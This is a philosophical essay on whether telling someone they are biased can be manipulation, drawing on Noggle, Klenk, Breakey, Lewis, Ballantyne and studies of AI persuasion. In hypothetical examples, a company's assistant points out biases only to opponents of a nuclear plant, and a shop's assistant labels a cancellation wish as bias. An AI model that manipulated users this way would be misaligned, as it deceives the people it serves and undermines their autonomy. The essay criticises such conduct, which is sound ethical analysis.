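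Accounts of this type also have to specify whether the reasons that matter depend on what the person knows or on the facts. Suppose the plant is dangerous. The remark improves Dana's reasoning, because what she knows makes it a reason to be less sure. But it also moves her away from the vote that the facts about the reactor give her most reason to cast. Whether it interferes with her response to reasons therefore depends on which kind of reasons the account uses.

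### Trickery, pressure and mistakes

In 1996, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of an ideal. Beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and people should attend to whatever is most relevant to their choice. A true remark can still draw someone's attention away from what is most relevant. If Dana spends the evening before the vote thinking about her own mind instead of the reactor, as the company intended, the company has misdirected her attention without telling her anything false.

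Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains that Noggle defines manipulation by the influencer's ideals, and argues that this has implausible results. Werner imagines a man, Egon, who sincerely believes that other people are in their ideal state when they serve his interests. Egon deceives them and plays on their emotions, but he never leads them away from what he considers ideal for them, so by Noggle's definition he never manipulates anyone. By the same definition, a company convinced that opponents of nuclear power ought to distrust all their fears could destroy Dana's confidence without manipulating her.

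Barnhill, in *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, keeps the core of Noggle's account but adds that the target must fall short in a way that is typically against her own interests. She compares two fathers. One makes his daughter feel guilty about a holiday in Brazil by telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she cancels it. The other makes his daughter feel guilty about embezzling from her employer, and she returns the money. Barnhill calls only the first case manipulation, since guilt is a fitting response to theft but not to taking a holiday.

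Self-doubt can be fitting or excessive in the same way. In the earlier example, learning of her bias gave Dana a reason to lower her confidence from 80% to 60%. A speaker who causes that much doubt has not led her astray, but one who makes her distrust everything she thinks about nuclear power has. Barnhill's condition about self-interest is harder to apply here, because Dana may be voting for the good of the town.

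People can also give in without being fooled. In a 1986 book on informed consent, Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he or she will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced, but takes the drug to stay on good terms. Faden and her colleagues treat such pressure, which falls between persuasion and coercion, as manipulation. One sentence on Dana's screen puts little pressure on her. But if the assistant brought up her bias every time she mentioned the vote, or a neighbour announced it at a town meeting, she might give in just to avoid looking irrational.

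Pressure can't explain every case of manipulation, since the doctor who chose between two accurate statistics put none on his patient. According to the encyclopedia, most philosophers who write about pressure claim only that it is one way to manipulate.

In his 2025 book, Noggle tries to unite trickery and pressure in what he calls the Mistake Account. He now argues that manipulation is influence that works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a faulty belief or emotion, or an akratic choice, one made against the person's own better judgement. Dana would have a faulty belief if the remark lowered her estimate too far, and would make an akratic choice if she voted for the plant while still thinking she ought to vote against it. If she corrects her estimate by the right amount and votes accordingly, then on this account nobody has manipulated her, whatever the company hoped.

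This account's disputed claim is that pressure works through akratic choices, in which people act against their better judgement. Faden's patient may have sensibly decided that a good relationship with the doctor matters more than winning an argument about one drug. The patient would then have yielded to pressure while acting on their better judgement.

### Indifference to reasons

On Klenk's own definition, a manipulator wants someone to do, think or feel something, and disregards whether the method used will show that person any reasons for it. He first called this disregard carelessness. Klenk (2024), in *Rethinking Manipulation*, prefers "indifference", because "careless" suggested laziness and many manipulators plan with great care. Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, compares manipulation to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, talk by someone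 who doesn't care whether it is true. The company's remark happens to give Dana a reason, but the company is indifferent in Klenk's sense because it would have sent the remark even if it gave no reason.

Most philosophers think that manipulation requires an intention. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, illustrate this with an apology imagined by Marcia Baron, in which a speaker is sorry for manipulating someone but says they hadn't realised they were doing it. The apology sounds strange because people assume that manipulators know what they are doing. Klenk's later account requires only that the influence have a function. A video site's recommendation system has the function of keeping people watching, and it picks videos regardless of whether they give anyone a reason to watch. An assistant could fit this description even if nobody had set it to work against Dana's side.

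The definition's drawback is its breadth. It includes parents who coax small children without explaining why, and Klenk acknowledges that it risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. He can accept some of these results because he uses "manipulation" as a neutral description and treats its wrongness as a separate question. But then showing that the company manipulated Dana would not be enough to show that it wronged her.

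### Manipulation without a definition

The philosopher Shlomo Cohen, whose book also appeared in 2025, thinks no definition of manipulation will cover every case. He treats it as a cluster concept, which applies to things according to how closely they resemble clear examples. The guiding image is of operating a person like a machine. Relevant features, none of them essential, include getting into someone's head, exploiting a psychological weakness, hiding what one is doing and departing from what people would expect in the situation.

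Any claim that Dana is biased intrudes on her thinking to some extent. The company's claim also depends on a hidden pattern and may exploit a fear of seeming irrational. If Dana had asked only for the accident record of similar plants, a comment on her psychology would also be unexpected. A bias claim from an even-handed assistant that she had asked to check her reasoning would have few of these features.

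Cohen's approach draws no sharp line between manipulation and other influence, so it can't settle borderline cases. It also counts kind acts as manipulation, such as calming someone's insecurities to make a conversation easier, and Cohen concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. The Journal of Practical Ethics planned a September 2026 issue of four articles by Cohen and Noggle.

Comparing three versions of the remark shows most clearly how the accounts differ. In the insistent version, the company is open about its aims, and its assistant keeps bringing up Dana's bias until she gives in.

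| Account | Even-handed | One-sided | Insistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No | Yes, unless Dana discovers the pattern | No |
| Failure to track reasons | No | Yes for Gorin; for Renzo, only if the company wants her to judge badly | Same as one-sided |
| Trickery | No | Yes, if the company expects more doubt than it thinks right | Same as one-sided |
| Pressure | No | No | Yes |
| Mistake | No | Yes, if she overcorrects | Yes, if she votes against her own judgement |
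| Indifference | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster | Unlike clear cases | Close to clear cases | Fairly close |

The verdicts on the even-handed assistant are based on the assumptions that it names the bias because the claim is true and that Dana can use the information. Someone who tells both neighbours about their biases only to discourage them from voting would deserve a harsher verdict.

### Leaving out facts that might mislead

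*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines omission through an argument about abortion between Anna and Bob. Anna supports a right to abortion and knows some facts about fetal development that might make Bob doubt her view. She doesn't mention them because she thinks Bob would draw the wrong conclusion from them. Everything she tells him is accurate, and she sincerely believes her conclusion.

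Breakey calls this rational manipulation, and gives five conditions for it:

- the speaker is trying to persuade someone of a claim;
- the speaker believes that the claim is true and justified;
- the speaker knows a true fact that the listener might take as important evidence against it;
- the speaker deliberately leaves that fact out for fear that it will mislead; and
- the listener has no compelling reason to expect the omission.

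The company's conversation with Lena can meet all five. Its managers may honestly believe the plant is safe and that telling her about Sam's optimism would only confuse her. If the assistant seems neutral, she has no reason to suspect that anything is missing. The same thing can happen when it talks to Dana about herself. Optimism bias could also affect her, pushing her estimate down while availability pushes it up. If the assistant mentions only availability, it tells her which way to correct her estimate even though the overall direction of her error is uncertain.

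Breakey thinks this wrongs listeners because they haven't agreed to it, because it bypasses their ability to weigh the evidence, and because they are entitled to form their own beliefs and make their own choices. He proposes a "sunlight test": rational manipulation works only if the listener doesn't know about it. If the company printed "we point out biases only to opponents" above the chat window, the remark would be unlikely to have the same effect.

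He also objects on practical grounds. Lena's new confidence would collapse as soon as she learned about Sam, and she might then resent the company and distrust it even when it was right. And people who decide what others can safely hear tend to overrate their own rationality, so someone who omits evidence to correct another person's bias may be biased too.

The philosopher Stephen John has defended some omissions of this kind. As Breakey reports, John argues that most people have a false, idealised picture of how science works. When they learn about normal but untidy scientific practices, they wrongly start to doubt well-founded results such as global warming. John concludes that experts may have good reason not to disclose those practices. Breakey replies that this treats people's beliefs as tools, and that wanting someone to believe the truth doesn't justify deceiving them. He allows that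 an extreme emergency might justify it, but a local vote with time for discussion is not such an emergency.

### The reply that all speech selects

A defender of the company might answer that every speaker has to choose what to say first and what to leave out, so it seems unfair to condemn the company for doing the same.

Breakey accepts part of this. A speaker with little time may give only the most important points, and may give some facts more prominence than others. Someone writing for a large audience can't address every reader's concerns. It also isn't manipulative to leave out what the listener already knows, or facts that the listener should expect to be left out. Jurors, for example, learn that the rules exclude certain evidence, and voters know that politicians argue for their own side. A teacher may leave out facts that would confuse children, because children have less claim to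 decide for themselves and the teaching should eventually equip them to do so.

Most of these excuses are weak for an assistant that presents itself as neutral. Breakey notes that lack of time becomes a weaker excuse as conversations grow longer or more frequent, and the assistant could tell Lena in one sentence that supporters have biases too. The encyclopedia answers the general point with the example of a man riding a crowded subway car to a job interview. He is bound to bump into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to shove a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes.

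The assistant's reason for mentioning some biases and not others therefore matters more than the fact that it selects. The assistant might leave out Sam's optimism bias because some psychologists dispute the evidence for it. That is a fair reason if the assistant would also leave out an equally disputed bias that counted against Dana. The standard is a pretext if the assistant applies it only when doing so helps the plant.

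### Making someone doubt her own judgement

In the encyclopedia's opening example, Irving could try to make Tonya doubt her own judgement so that she relies on his advice. A true claim about her bias may justify the doubt, but it gives her no reason to rely on him. Likewise, the fact that Dana overestimates the danger is not evidence that the company estimates it correctly.

In the earlier example, Dana puts the chance that the plant is unsafe at 60% once she knows about her bias. If she then hears "safe" from an independent judge as reliable as Sam was first thought to be, she should drop to 27%. If that judge is as biased as she is, in the opposite direction, she should drop only to 50%. To know how far to move, she needs to know how reliable the speaker is, and she can't learn that from a remark about her own mind. Christensen's sleepless doctor could return to the patient's symptoms after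 the nurse's remark, whereas Irving wants Tonya to return to him.

The encyclopedia calls Irving's tactic gaslighting, which is the subject of a 2024 book by the philosopher Kate Abramson. One account surveyed in the encyclopedia describes gaslighting as tricking someone into wrongly assessing how reliable her own judgement is. On that account, an accurate bias claim is not gaslighting, because it gives Dana a better idea of how far to trust her estimate. It comes closer if the speaker treats a problem with one estimate as proof that her judgement is unreliable in general, for example by telling her that she can't think straight about anything nuclear. Breakey also distinguishes rational manipulation from straightforward gaslighting, since the manipulator he describes believes the conclusion she argues for. The company could therefore manipulate Dana without gaslighting her.

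Someone can also make accurate remarks to prepare for a later deception. Gorin imagines planning to tell someone an outrageous lie in two months. To win the person's trust, he spends those months giving sensible advice, sound arguments and easily verified claims. He then has to leave the country and never tells the lie. Gorin thinks he was manipulating the person throughout, even though all his advice was good. Similarly, suppose the company's assistant had spent a year correctly pointing out biases in Dana's shopping and travel plans. If the company had offered that help so that she would trust it about the plant, the help would have been part of the manipulation.

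### Calling a wish to cancel a bias

A business can use the same tactic to make money. Suppose Dana tells an online shop's assistant that she wants to cancel her monthly coffee subscription. The assistant replies that this is availability bias, because she remembers two late parcels and forgets the ten that arrived on time. That may be true, but people also tend to leave arrangements as they are, and many keep paying for things they no longer use. The assistant never mentions that tendency to customers who stay, because their inertia earns the shop money.

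When companies make subscriptions hard to cancel, Klenk says, the design has the function of locking customers in, even if no individual designer intended it. A claim about bias that Dana sees before reaching the cancel button could have the same function. Susser and colleagues recognise that online manipulation can harm people financially, but they consider the threat to people's autonomy a deeper harm.

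The label may not fit. If Dana thinks her parcels usually arrive late, the delivery record can show that she is wrong. But if she no longer wants the coffee, she hasn't estimated anything, so there is no correct answer that a bias could have made her miss. Treating her wish as an error makes her defend a decision she doesn't need to justify.

The shop's motive is obvious, so it is hard to call the influence hidden. Klenk gives a similar example of a woman who works in online marketing and does not plan to have children. As her thirtieth birthday approaches, she sees more and more advertisements for baby products. She knows exactly how and why they reach her, yet she begins to doubt her plans. Klenk thinks this is manipulation even though she understands it.

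Under Breakey's conditions, whether the remark is manipulative depends on what Dana expects. Customers know that salespeople argue for their products, so they can allow for it. He adds that expectations become less clear when someone has two roles, as when a person buys a car from a close friend who is a car dealer. A shop's assistant that offers to help Dana "make the right decision" creates the same confusion. It would be fairer for the assistant to tell her that two of her last twelve parcels came late and offer her a discount to stay. She could then check the facts and would be free to turn the offer down.

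### What makes a bias claim suspect

Most of these accounts would count some of the same features against a bias claim. One is that the speaker chose it for its effect and would have kept quiet about a bias that pushed the other way. Gorin and Klenk object to this directly, and this kind of selection is how Lena ended up at 73%. A related warning sign is that the remark would lose its force if the listener knew how the speaker had selected it. Such a remark would fail Breakey's test, and Susser and colleagues define manipulation by this feature.

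A claim is also suspect when it creates more doubt than it justifies. A bare label can easily do this because it doesn't tell Dana how far to correct her estimate. If the speaker then treats her denial as further proof of the bias, she has no way to limit the doubt. It is worse if the remark replaces evidence about the plant and leaves her with only the speaker's opinion to go on. Repeating the remark after she has considered and rejected it pressures her without giving her a new reason to accept it.

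The truth of the remark doesn't excuse any of this, and neither would the plant turning out to be safe. Klenk makes the point with Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that his wife has been unfaithful. If she had been, Othello's belief would have been true, but he could still have complained about how Iago led him to it.

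## The view that one should argue the question and leave the person out

On this view, a speaker who thinks Dana is wrong about the plant should talk about the plant and say nothing about her mind, because that is the surest way to avoid manipulating her with such a remark. The objection to such remarks applies to the even-handed assistant as well as the company's, because even an honest remark about her bias changes the subject from the reactor to her.

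C. S. Lewis, the novelist and Christian writer, made the best-known case for this view in a 1941 essay, which he later expanded. He complained that people no longer showed that an opponent was mistaken, but assumed it and went straight on to explain what had led him astray. Lewis called this Bulverism, after an imaginary man named Ezekiel Bulver who picked up the habit at the age of five. Bulver's father was arguing that any two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother replied that her husband only thought so because he was a man. Even if she was right about why he believed it, her reply had no bearing on whether it was true.

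Lewis also imagined doing his accounts and concluding that he had plenty of money in the bank. Someone who suspects wishful thinking has to check his sums rather than study his wishes, since some of the things people wish for are true. If the sums are right, his wishes don't matter. They may help explain a mistake, but only after someone has found one by checking the sums.

The earlier figures for Dana support this. When availability bias distorts her judgement, her verdict of "unsafe" is still right in 90 of 150 cases, so someone who heard about the bias and concluded that the plant was safe would be wrong 60% of the time.

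Anyone can use the trick, too. In Lewis's day, followers of Freud traced beliefs to hidden complexes, and followers of Marx traced them to class interest. Lewis asked both whether every thought is tainted or only some. If every thought is, so are the theories of Freud and Marx. If only some are, we need a way to tell which, and he thought the only way was to examine the arguments. Dana's town has the same problem, because once the assistant has told Lena about both neighbours' biases, she is back at 50% and has learned nothing about the reactor.

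A bank balance is a convenient example for Lewis because anyone with the figures can check it. No calculation can show what will happen at one power plant, but the town has engineering reports and accident records, and Lewis would advise arguing about those.

### Where a belief comes from

Logicians use the term "genetic fallacy" for judging a belief true or false by its origin. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists had good reason to accept the ring because it explained how benzene behaves.

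The origin of a belief can also be the evidence for it. In *You just believe that because*, the philosopher Roger White (2010) begins with an example: he believes that a man called Tom has a baby boy because he remembers that the child's name is Owen, which is usually a boy's name. That memory is both part of the cause of his belief and his reason for holding it. Telling him "you just believe that because of the name" would describe his evidence without giving him any reason to doubt the belief.

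"You just believe that because of Fukushima" is open to the same reply. A meltdown at one reactor is evidence about reactors, so the accident may be Dana's reason as well as the cause of her belief. The word "just" implies that she has no basis for her belief except a vivid memory, which the speaker still has to show.

White is sceptical about how much such origin stories can undermine a belief. Some philosophers hold that discovering an irrelevant influence on a belief should lower someone's confidence only as far as it gives her reason to think she reasoned badly. Suppose the pictures from Fukushima frightened Dana into spending a month reading inspection reports. The fear is a cause of her belief, since without it she would have no opinion about the plant. But it led her to collect evidence, and it doesn't count against what she found. It would count against her belief if she had skipped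 the reports and the pictures alone had raised her estimate. A speaker who knows only that the pictures frightened her can't tell which happened.

How someone came to a belief does matter if they would have come to it whether or not it was true, so Christensen's volunteer should worry about the drug in his coffee. But by the earlier figures, even a bias that bad would only return Dana to the 50% she started from.

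### When a charge of bias is fair

Suppose that before Dana speaks at the town meeting, a supporter of the plant warns everyone that she suffers from availability bias. Logicians call this poisoning the well, because it discredits her before anyone has heard her. If she then reads out the accident record of similar plants, the warning gives nobody a reason to doubt the figures, but people may listen less carefully.

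The philosopher Douglas Walton, who wrote at length about personal attacks in argument, did not think that every charge of bias is a fallacy. He judged the charge by the kind of conversation people are having. Saying that a car salesman favours his own cars is not much of a criticism, because nobody expects him to be balanced. The same charge is a criticism when someone argues for one side while supposedly taking part in an open-minded inquiry. A consultant might present herself to the town as an independent expert when the plant's builder is paying her. Her opponents could fairly point this out, and the town could then trust her report less and check it more closely, but her opponents would still have to find any mistakes in it.

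Anyone can verify the fact behind a charge like this, such as a payment, but the charge against Dana rests on a guess about her thinking. She also has no stake in whether the builder succeeds, and nothing suggests that she is pretending to be neutral. By this standard, telling Dana who owns the company's assistant is easier to justify than having the assistant tell her about her bias.

*Magic words*, a 2020 post on The Non Sequitur, a blog about argumentation, points out that scholars name bad arguments to improve debate, but people then use the names against each other, invoking them like Harry Potter's spells instead of offering constructive criticism. Another post on the blog, *The Socratic problem for fallacy theory*, quotes a researcher who began studying confirmation bias on the assumption that it was widespread and harmful. The researcher came to think that the term covers several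 loosely connected tendencies, and that letting prior beliefs influence one's reasoning may often be sensible.

*The Socratic problem for fallacy theory* argues that explaining a mistake by bias leads back to the question of what good reasoning would have been. To say that Dana overestimates the danger, a speaker needs some idea of the right estimate, and could simply give her that estimate and the reasons for it. This argument has an exception, because a person can know that a method is unreliable without knowing the right answer, as the pilot Aisha does when she reads her altitude. But a speaker who relies on that exception has to say what corresponds to the altimeter in Dana's case.

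### Being diagnosed instead of answered

Even an accurate remark about someone's bias can feel insulting. The philosopher P. F. Strawson offers a way to understand this in *Freedom and Resentment* (1962), although his subject is blame and free will. If someone treads on my hand, apparently out of contempt, I resent it. I may drop the resentment for two kinds of reason. One is that he didn't see my hand, or that somebody pushed him. I could still resent him on another occasion. The other is that he is a small child or seriously mentally ill, so resentment no longer seems the right response to him at all.

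In the second case, Strawson says, we tend to adopt an "objective attitude". We see the person as someone to manage, treat, train or perhaps avoid. We can talk and even negotiate with him, but we can only pretend to reason with him. We can also see ordinary adults this way to escape the strain of dealing with them, to decide on a policy or to satisfy our curiosity, though Strawson thinks we can't do so for long.

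Telling Dana "Your accident figures are out of date" treats her as someone who lacks a fact and would want it. Telling her "That is availability bias" can sound more like a comment on a patient, because it treats Fukushima, which she offered as a reason, as a symptom. It is also harder to know how to answer than a counterargument would be.

A bias claim needn't have this effect. Strawson allows that the two attitudes can coexist, and a friend can notice that Dana is frightened while still taking her argument seriously. It helps that the bias is common, because a speaker who says "I do this too" is describing a mistake that competent people make.

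In his doctoral dissertation, *The Ethics of Persuasion*, Galley (2026) imagines David, a professor who stops at a diner on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation. His waitress, Rebecca, is pregnant and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child because she believes the government has falsified the science. David has the evidence she needs, but he decides that she can't weigh it properly and says nothing. Galley argues that David has treated Rebecca paternalistically, even though he has done nothing to her, because he distrusted her ability to engage with reasons, withheld them on that basis, and assumed that he was the better judge of what she could handle.

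Galley thinks we should attribute such disagreements to errors of reasoning rather than an inability to reason. "You have overestimated this risk" attributes an error to Dana, while "you can't think straight about nuclear power" attributes an inability. His argument also shows that we can leave a person's psychology out of a discussion and still engage with her about the question. David was at fault for keeping his evidence about vaccines to himself, and he could have shared it without mentioning Rebecca's psychology.

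### How far evidence alone can change minds

David's excuse was that arguing with Rebecca would be futile. If he were right about people like her, speakers would have a practical reason to work on the person instead of arguing the question. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tested what makes arguments persuasive to people who believe conspiracy theories, a group with a reputation for ignoring evidence.

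They ran two experiments with a total of 2,193 adults in the United States, recruited online. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they found convincing and gave their reasons. An AI model summed up the belief in a sentence, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The analysis included only people who began at 50 or above. Most participants then had three rounds of conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, and rated the same sentence again afterwards.

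The first experiment had 1,290 participants and used GPT-4, an OpenAI model. The researchers started from a standard version of the conversation and changed one thing at a time.

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 10.9 |
| AI aims to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 |
| Participants know that the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 |
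| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Rated sentence omits the participant's own evidence | 13.3 |
| Participants rate the belief before giving their evidence | 10.3 |
| AI persuades without facts or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker than the standard one. The AI still told people it thought the theory was false, but then used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, such as asking them to think of the victims of the September 11 attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. Of the people who started above 50, 5.7% ended below 50, compared with 16.5% in the standard version.

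The second experiment had 903 participants and used a later model, GPT-5.2. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the standard conversation and by 11.8 after a single message written for each participant. It fell by 1.4 among people who talked to the AI about something unrelated, such as cats and dogs, so very little of the change came from rating the same sentence twice.

These results suggest that argument can reach such people. In the first experiment, even participants who called their theory very important to how they see the world moved by an average of 8 points in the versions that used evidence. The influence also seems to survive some openness, since participants who knew that the AI wanted to change their minds still changed them. The company's assistant, by contrast, would probably lose its influence over Lena if she knew how it chose its remarks.

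However, that openness could have weakened the effect by a fairly large amount without the experiment detecting it. Each comparison in the first study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 6 or 7 points, more than half the standard effect. The best estimate is that disclosing the aim reduced the effect by 1.8 points, but the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 6.1 to a gain of 2.5. The weak version also lacked facts, sources and reasoning all at once, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

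Costello and colleagues did not test bias claims. The AI did not set out in any version of the study to tell people that a bias explained their belief, so the results can't show whether doing so would have helped or backfired. The nearest evidence comes from a second AI's ratings of the persuasive strategies in the opening messages. Messages that attended more to the psychological needs behind a belief also tended to build more rapport, and they were no more effective. Messages that pointed out more flaws in the participant's argument also tended to present more evidence, and these were followed by larger changes in belief. The researchers did not vary these strategies independently, so this is only a hint, but it fits the advice to criticise the argument rather than the person making it.

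### An assistant trained not to push

An AI company can train its models to follow a version of this advice. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), which is mainly about a test of political even-handedness, lists examples of character traits the company has used to train its Claude models since early 2024. In this training, the model is rewarded for responses that come closer to a written trait. One trait, on subjects that might involve biases, reads in part: "it's not my place to push humans to challenge their perspectives". The model should present objective data without suggesting that people need to change their mindset, and should see its role as informing them rather than guiding their personal development or challenging their beliefs. Anthropic calls the process experimental and regularly revises the traits, so it may have trained later models differently.

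An assistant that kept to this trait would not have to guess what Dana is thinking. It also couldn't label opponents of the plant more often than supporters, because it would label nobody. It could still influence the vote unfairly by misleading Lena with data chosen to favour one side.

The assistant might not become much less persuasive. In the experiment by Costello and colleagues, participants' belief fell about as far when the AI set out to inform them as when it set out to persuade them. The comparison is only partial, because that AI also explained which of the participant's claims were false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. A model that interpreted Anthropic's trait cautiously might not go that far.

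A strict reading of the trait rules out much more than claims about bias. If Dana guesses that serious reactor accidents are ten times as common as they are, the true figure challenges her belief however neutrally the assistant presents it. Asking her what she would expect to find if the plant were safe also pushes her to challenge her perspective, and it is one of the better-supported ways to reduce bias. The question requires no diagnosis, so someone who objects only to diagnosing people has no reason to forbid it.

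### When someone's judgement is the question

Under Lewis's rule, the nurse should not have told the sleepless doctor how long he had been awake, because she couldn't first show that his diagnosis was wrong. But unlike Bulver's mother, she didn't assume that it was wrong. She gave him a reason to check it. Lewis's rule is a good one for people who want to refute a claim, but it goes too far if it also forbids them from asking for a second look.

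It also works better for people who can examine the evidence themselves than for people who can't. If Lena has no time to read the engineering reports, she has to rely on what Dana and Sam tell her, so their reliability is part of her evidence. A jury is in the same position with an eyewitness. Lewis could check the sums in his example, but most people deciding about a reactor must trust someone else's calculations. The more of the evidence Lena studies herself, the less her neighbours' biases should matter to her. A speaker who wants to help her could therefore either tell her about both neighbours or show her the reports, from which she would also learn something about the plant.

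Some people want a diagnosis. Dana might show the assistant her letter to the local newspaper and ask whether she is giving Fukushima too much weight. A reply of only accident statistics would not answer her question. Strawson's worry is weaker here because Dana has asked for help examining her own thinking. Refusing because she might not cope with the answer would be closer to what David did to Rebecca.

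Another reply is that keeping quiet can leave a serious mistake uncorrected. The speaker can usually avoid this by offering evidence about the question, as David should have done. That may fail if the problem is how the person handles evidence. Suppose Dana accepts two alarming reports without asking who wrote them, then rejects three reassuring ones because of who did. More reports are unlikely to help, and somebody ought to point out the pattern. They would be discussing reasoning she has already shared, and they can describe how she treated the five reports, which she can check, without naming a bias or guessing at its cause.

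This view is hardest to defend when the speaker has no evidence about the question itself. An air traffic controller can see Aisha's altitude but not her fuel gauges, so he can only tell her that she may be short of oxygen and shouldn't trust her arithmetic. If he says nothing, she may crash into the Pacific. He is right to speak, but he is relying on a measurement of her altitude, whereas someone who tells Dana that she is biased usually has to infer it from what she says.

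## How anyone can know that a person is biased

All three views depend on whether the speaker has good grounds for the bias claim. People who regard the remark as honest help must assume that the label is true. The even-handed assistant was not manipulative only on the assumption that the bias it named was real. People who would leave Dana's psychology out of the argument can still make an exception for the pilot Aisha, because the air traffic controller can read her altitude, while nobody has a similar instrument for checking whether Dana is biased.

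In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, the philosopher Ballantyne (2015) discusses people who hold on to an opinion by deciding that whoever disagrees is biased. In one example, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Robert Nozick discussed politics patiently and at length without ever agreeing. Putnam concluded that a certain mix of emotions and judgements kept Nozick from seeing the matter properly.

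According to Ballantyne, calling someone biased means saying that she tends to judge a matter unreliably, though she may still be right on a given occasion. To show that Dana is biased, the speaker therefore needs evidence about how Dana forms her judgements. Showing that she is wrong about the plant would not be enough.

### Arguing from the disagreement

Sam might reason that the plant is safe, so Dana must be mistaken. Since she has read the same reports, is as clever as he is, and hasn't made a careless slip, he might conclude that her mistake must come from bias. Ballantyne calls this "dogmatic dismissal". The reasoning is flawed because Sam could use it to dismiss anyone who disagrees with him, including people who know far more than he does, and so never have to change his mind. Dana could also use the same reasoning to dismiss Sam.

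People tend to infer bias from disagreement. Ballantyne cites a 2005 experiment in which American and Canadian students who opposed the invasion of Iraq saw more self-interest in the US president's decision than students who supported it. Psychologists trace this to "naive realism", the assumption that one sees the world as it is. Someone who makes that assumption expects any fair and well-informed person to agree with them, and looks for a bias in those who don't.

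A better argument starts from evidence that allows only one reasonable answer. Members of the Flat Earth Society know about the photographs from space and still deny that the earth is round. The philosopher Peter van Inwagen asks what we can say of them except that they are "intellectually perverse". Ballantyne accepts that bias can be the best explanation in such a case, but he thinks few of the disagreements people care about involve evidence this strong.

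Sam could argue this way if Dana had seen the operating records and still insisted that no reactor had ever run for a year without a meltdown. But two careful people could read the engineering reports and disagree about whether the new plant is too dangerous for the town.

### Arguing from one's own clear head

Another philosopher, Richard Fumerton, has argued that he can discount some of his opponents because he knows himself better than many other academics know themselves. He thinks this gives him a more neutral perspective on philosophy and politics, though he admits that saying so may make him sound like "a bit of a jerk". As Ballantyne reconstructs the argument, one side has made a mistake because of bias, Fumerton has reason to think it wasn't him, and so it was the other side.

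A person's claim to be unbiased is weak evidence that they are. In *The Bias Blind Spot* (Pronin, Lin and Ross, 2002), 24 Stanford students rated how strongly they and the average American showed each of eight biases described to them. On a scale from 1 to 9, they gave themselves an average of 5.31 and the average American 6.75. Students in another class gave themselves 5.05 and their classmates 5.85, so the gap doesn't come only from students comparing themselves with a less educated public.

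The second class did not think they were any better than their classmates at avoiding procrastination, stage fright or overoptimistic deadlines. People eventually notice these failings in themselves, when the essay is late or their hands start to shake. Most biases produce no such signs. Ballantyne explains that people judge others by their behaviour but judge themselves by looking inward, which rarely reveals a bias.

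He compares this with experiments on thin air in which the physiologist J. S. Haldane and his colleagues sat in a steel chamber while a pump lowered the pressure. Haldane always felt sane at the time and realised only afterwards that he could not have been. Once, onlookers saw that two scientists had turned blue and were shaking, and let the air back in. One of the two wrote an indignant, barely legible note that read "some bastard has turned tap". Someone in that chamber needs an oxygen gauge, and Ballantyne thinks a person who claims to be unbiased likewise needs a check that does not depend on how their thinking feels.

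Being clever is not such a check. In 2012, the psychologists Richard West, Russell Meserve and Keith Stanovich found that people who scored higher on measures of cognitive ability had slightly larger blind spots. The LessWrong post *The New Yorker article on cognitive biases* corrects the claim, made in a popular account of this result, that clever people are more prone to biases in general. West and his colleagues said that most biases are less common among people of higher ability, and that the blind spot is an exception.

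In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) tested three explanations for why people see themselves as less biased than others, using 1,057 adults in Canada and the United States. One explanation was that people who claim to be less biased are right. Participants who did better on a reasoning test again reported larger blind spots, with a correlation of 0.20 in both experiments. But a larger blind spot hardly ever went with a smaller bias on the matching task, so they rejected this explanation.

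Researchers found only weak support for the idea that people judge themselves by looking inward. Participants said they relied more on how people generally behave than on looking inward, both for themselves and for others, although the difference was smaller for themselves. A measure of this tendency accounted for about 1% of the variation in the bias blind spot.

Mandel and colleagues favour a third explanation, that the blind spot comes largely from how researchers ask the question. Participants read that people show a certain bias and then rate the average person. They can reasonably repeat what they have just read, but the description gives them no information about themselves in particular. In the first experiment, 74% of participants gave others an average rating above the middle of the scale, and 50% gave themselves one. Their ratings of themselves also varied more.

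The evidence for this is less decisive than it looks. Anyone who thinks others are more biased, for whatever reason, will rate more of them above the midpoint, and the researchers did not vary what they told people beforehand. Pronin and colleagues also found a gap when students judged a particular partner instead of an average person. The experiments may exaggerate the blind spot, but they are no reason for people to trust their own feeling of being fair.

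The blind spot is a finding about people in general, so Dana can't use it to show that Sam is biased. It does give Sam a reason to check his own thinking before he comments on hers, since a possible error justifies a check but not an accusation.

### Arguing from a known source of bias

Ballantyne borrows his most promising case from Christensen. At a school music contest, a listener is convinced that Kirsten played much better than Aksel. The man in the next seat, who thinks the opposite, turns out to be Aksel's father. The listener can discount his opinion without assuming that Kirsten played better, because parents generally find it hard to judge their own children's performances.

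This argument has three conditions:

- a certain factor tends to bias judgements of this kind;
- the factor is present in this person's case; and
- the speaker knows of nothing that offsets it.

Ballantyne calls something that offsets a bias an "enlightening factor". If Aksel's father were a professional contest judge trained to avoid favouritism, for example, the fact that he is a father would no longer be enough to show that he is biased. A speaker could always meet the last condition by not looking for such factors, so Ballantyne adds that the speaker must have searched for them adequately. He doubts that people usually do this, because someone who is sure of being right looks for what misled an opponent rather than for what might have offset her bias.

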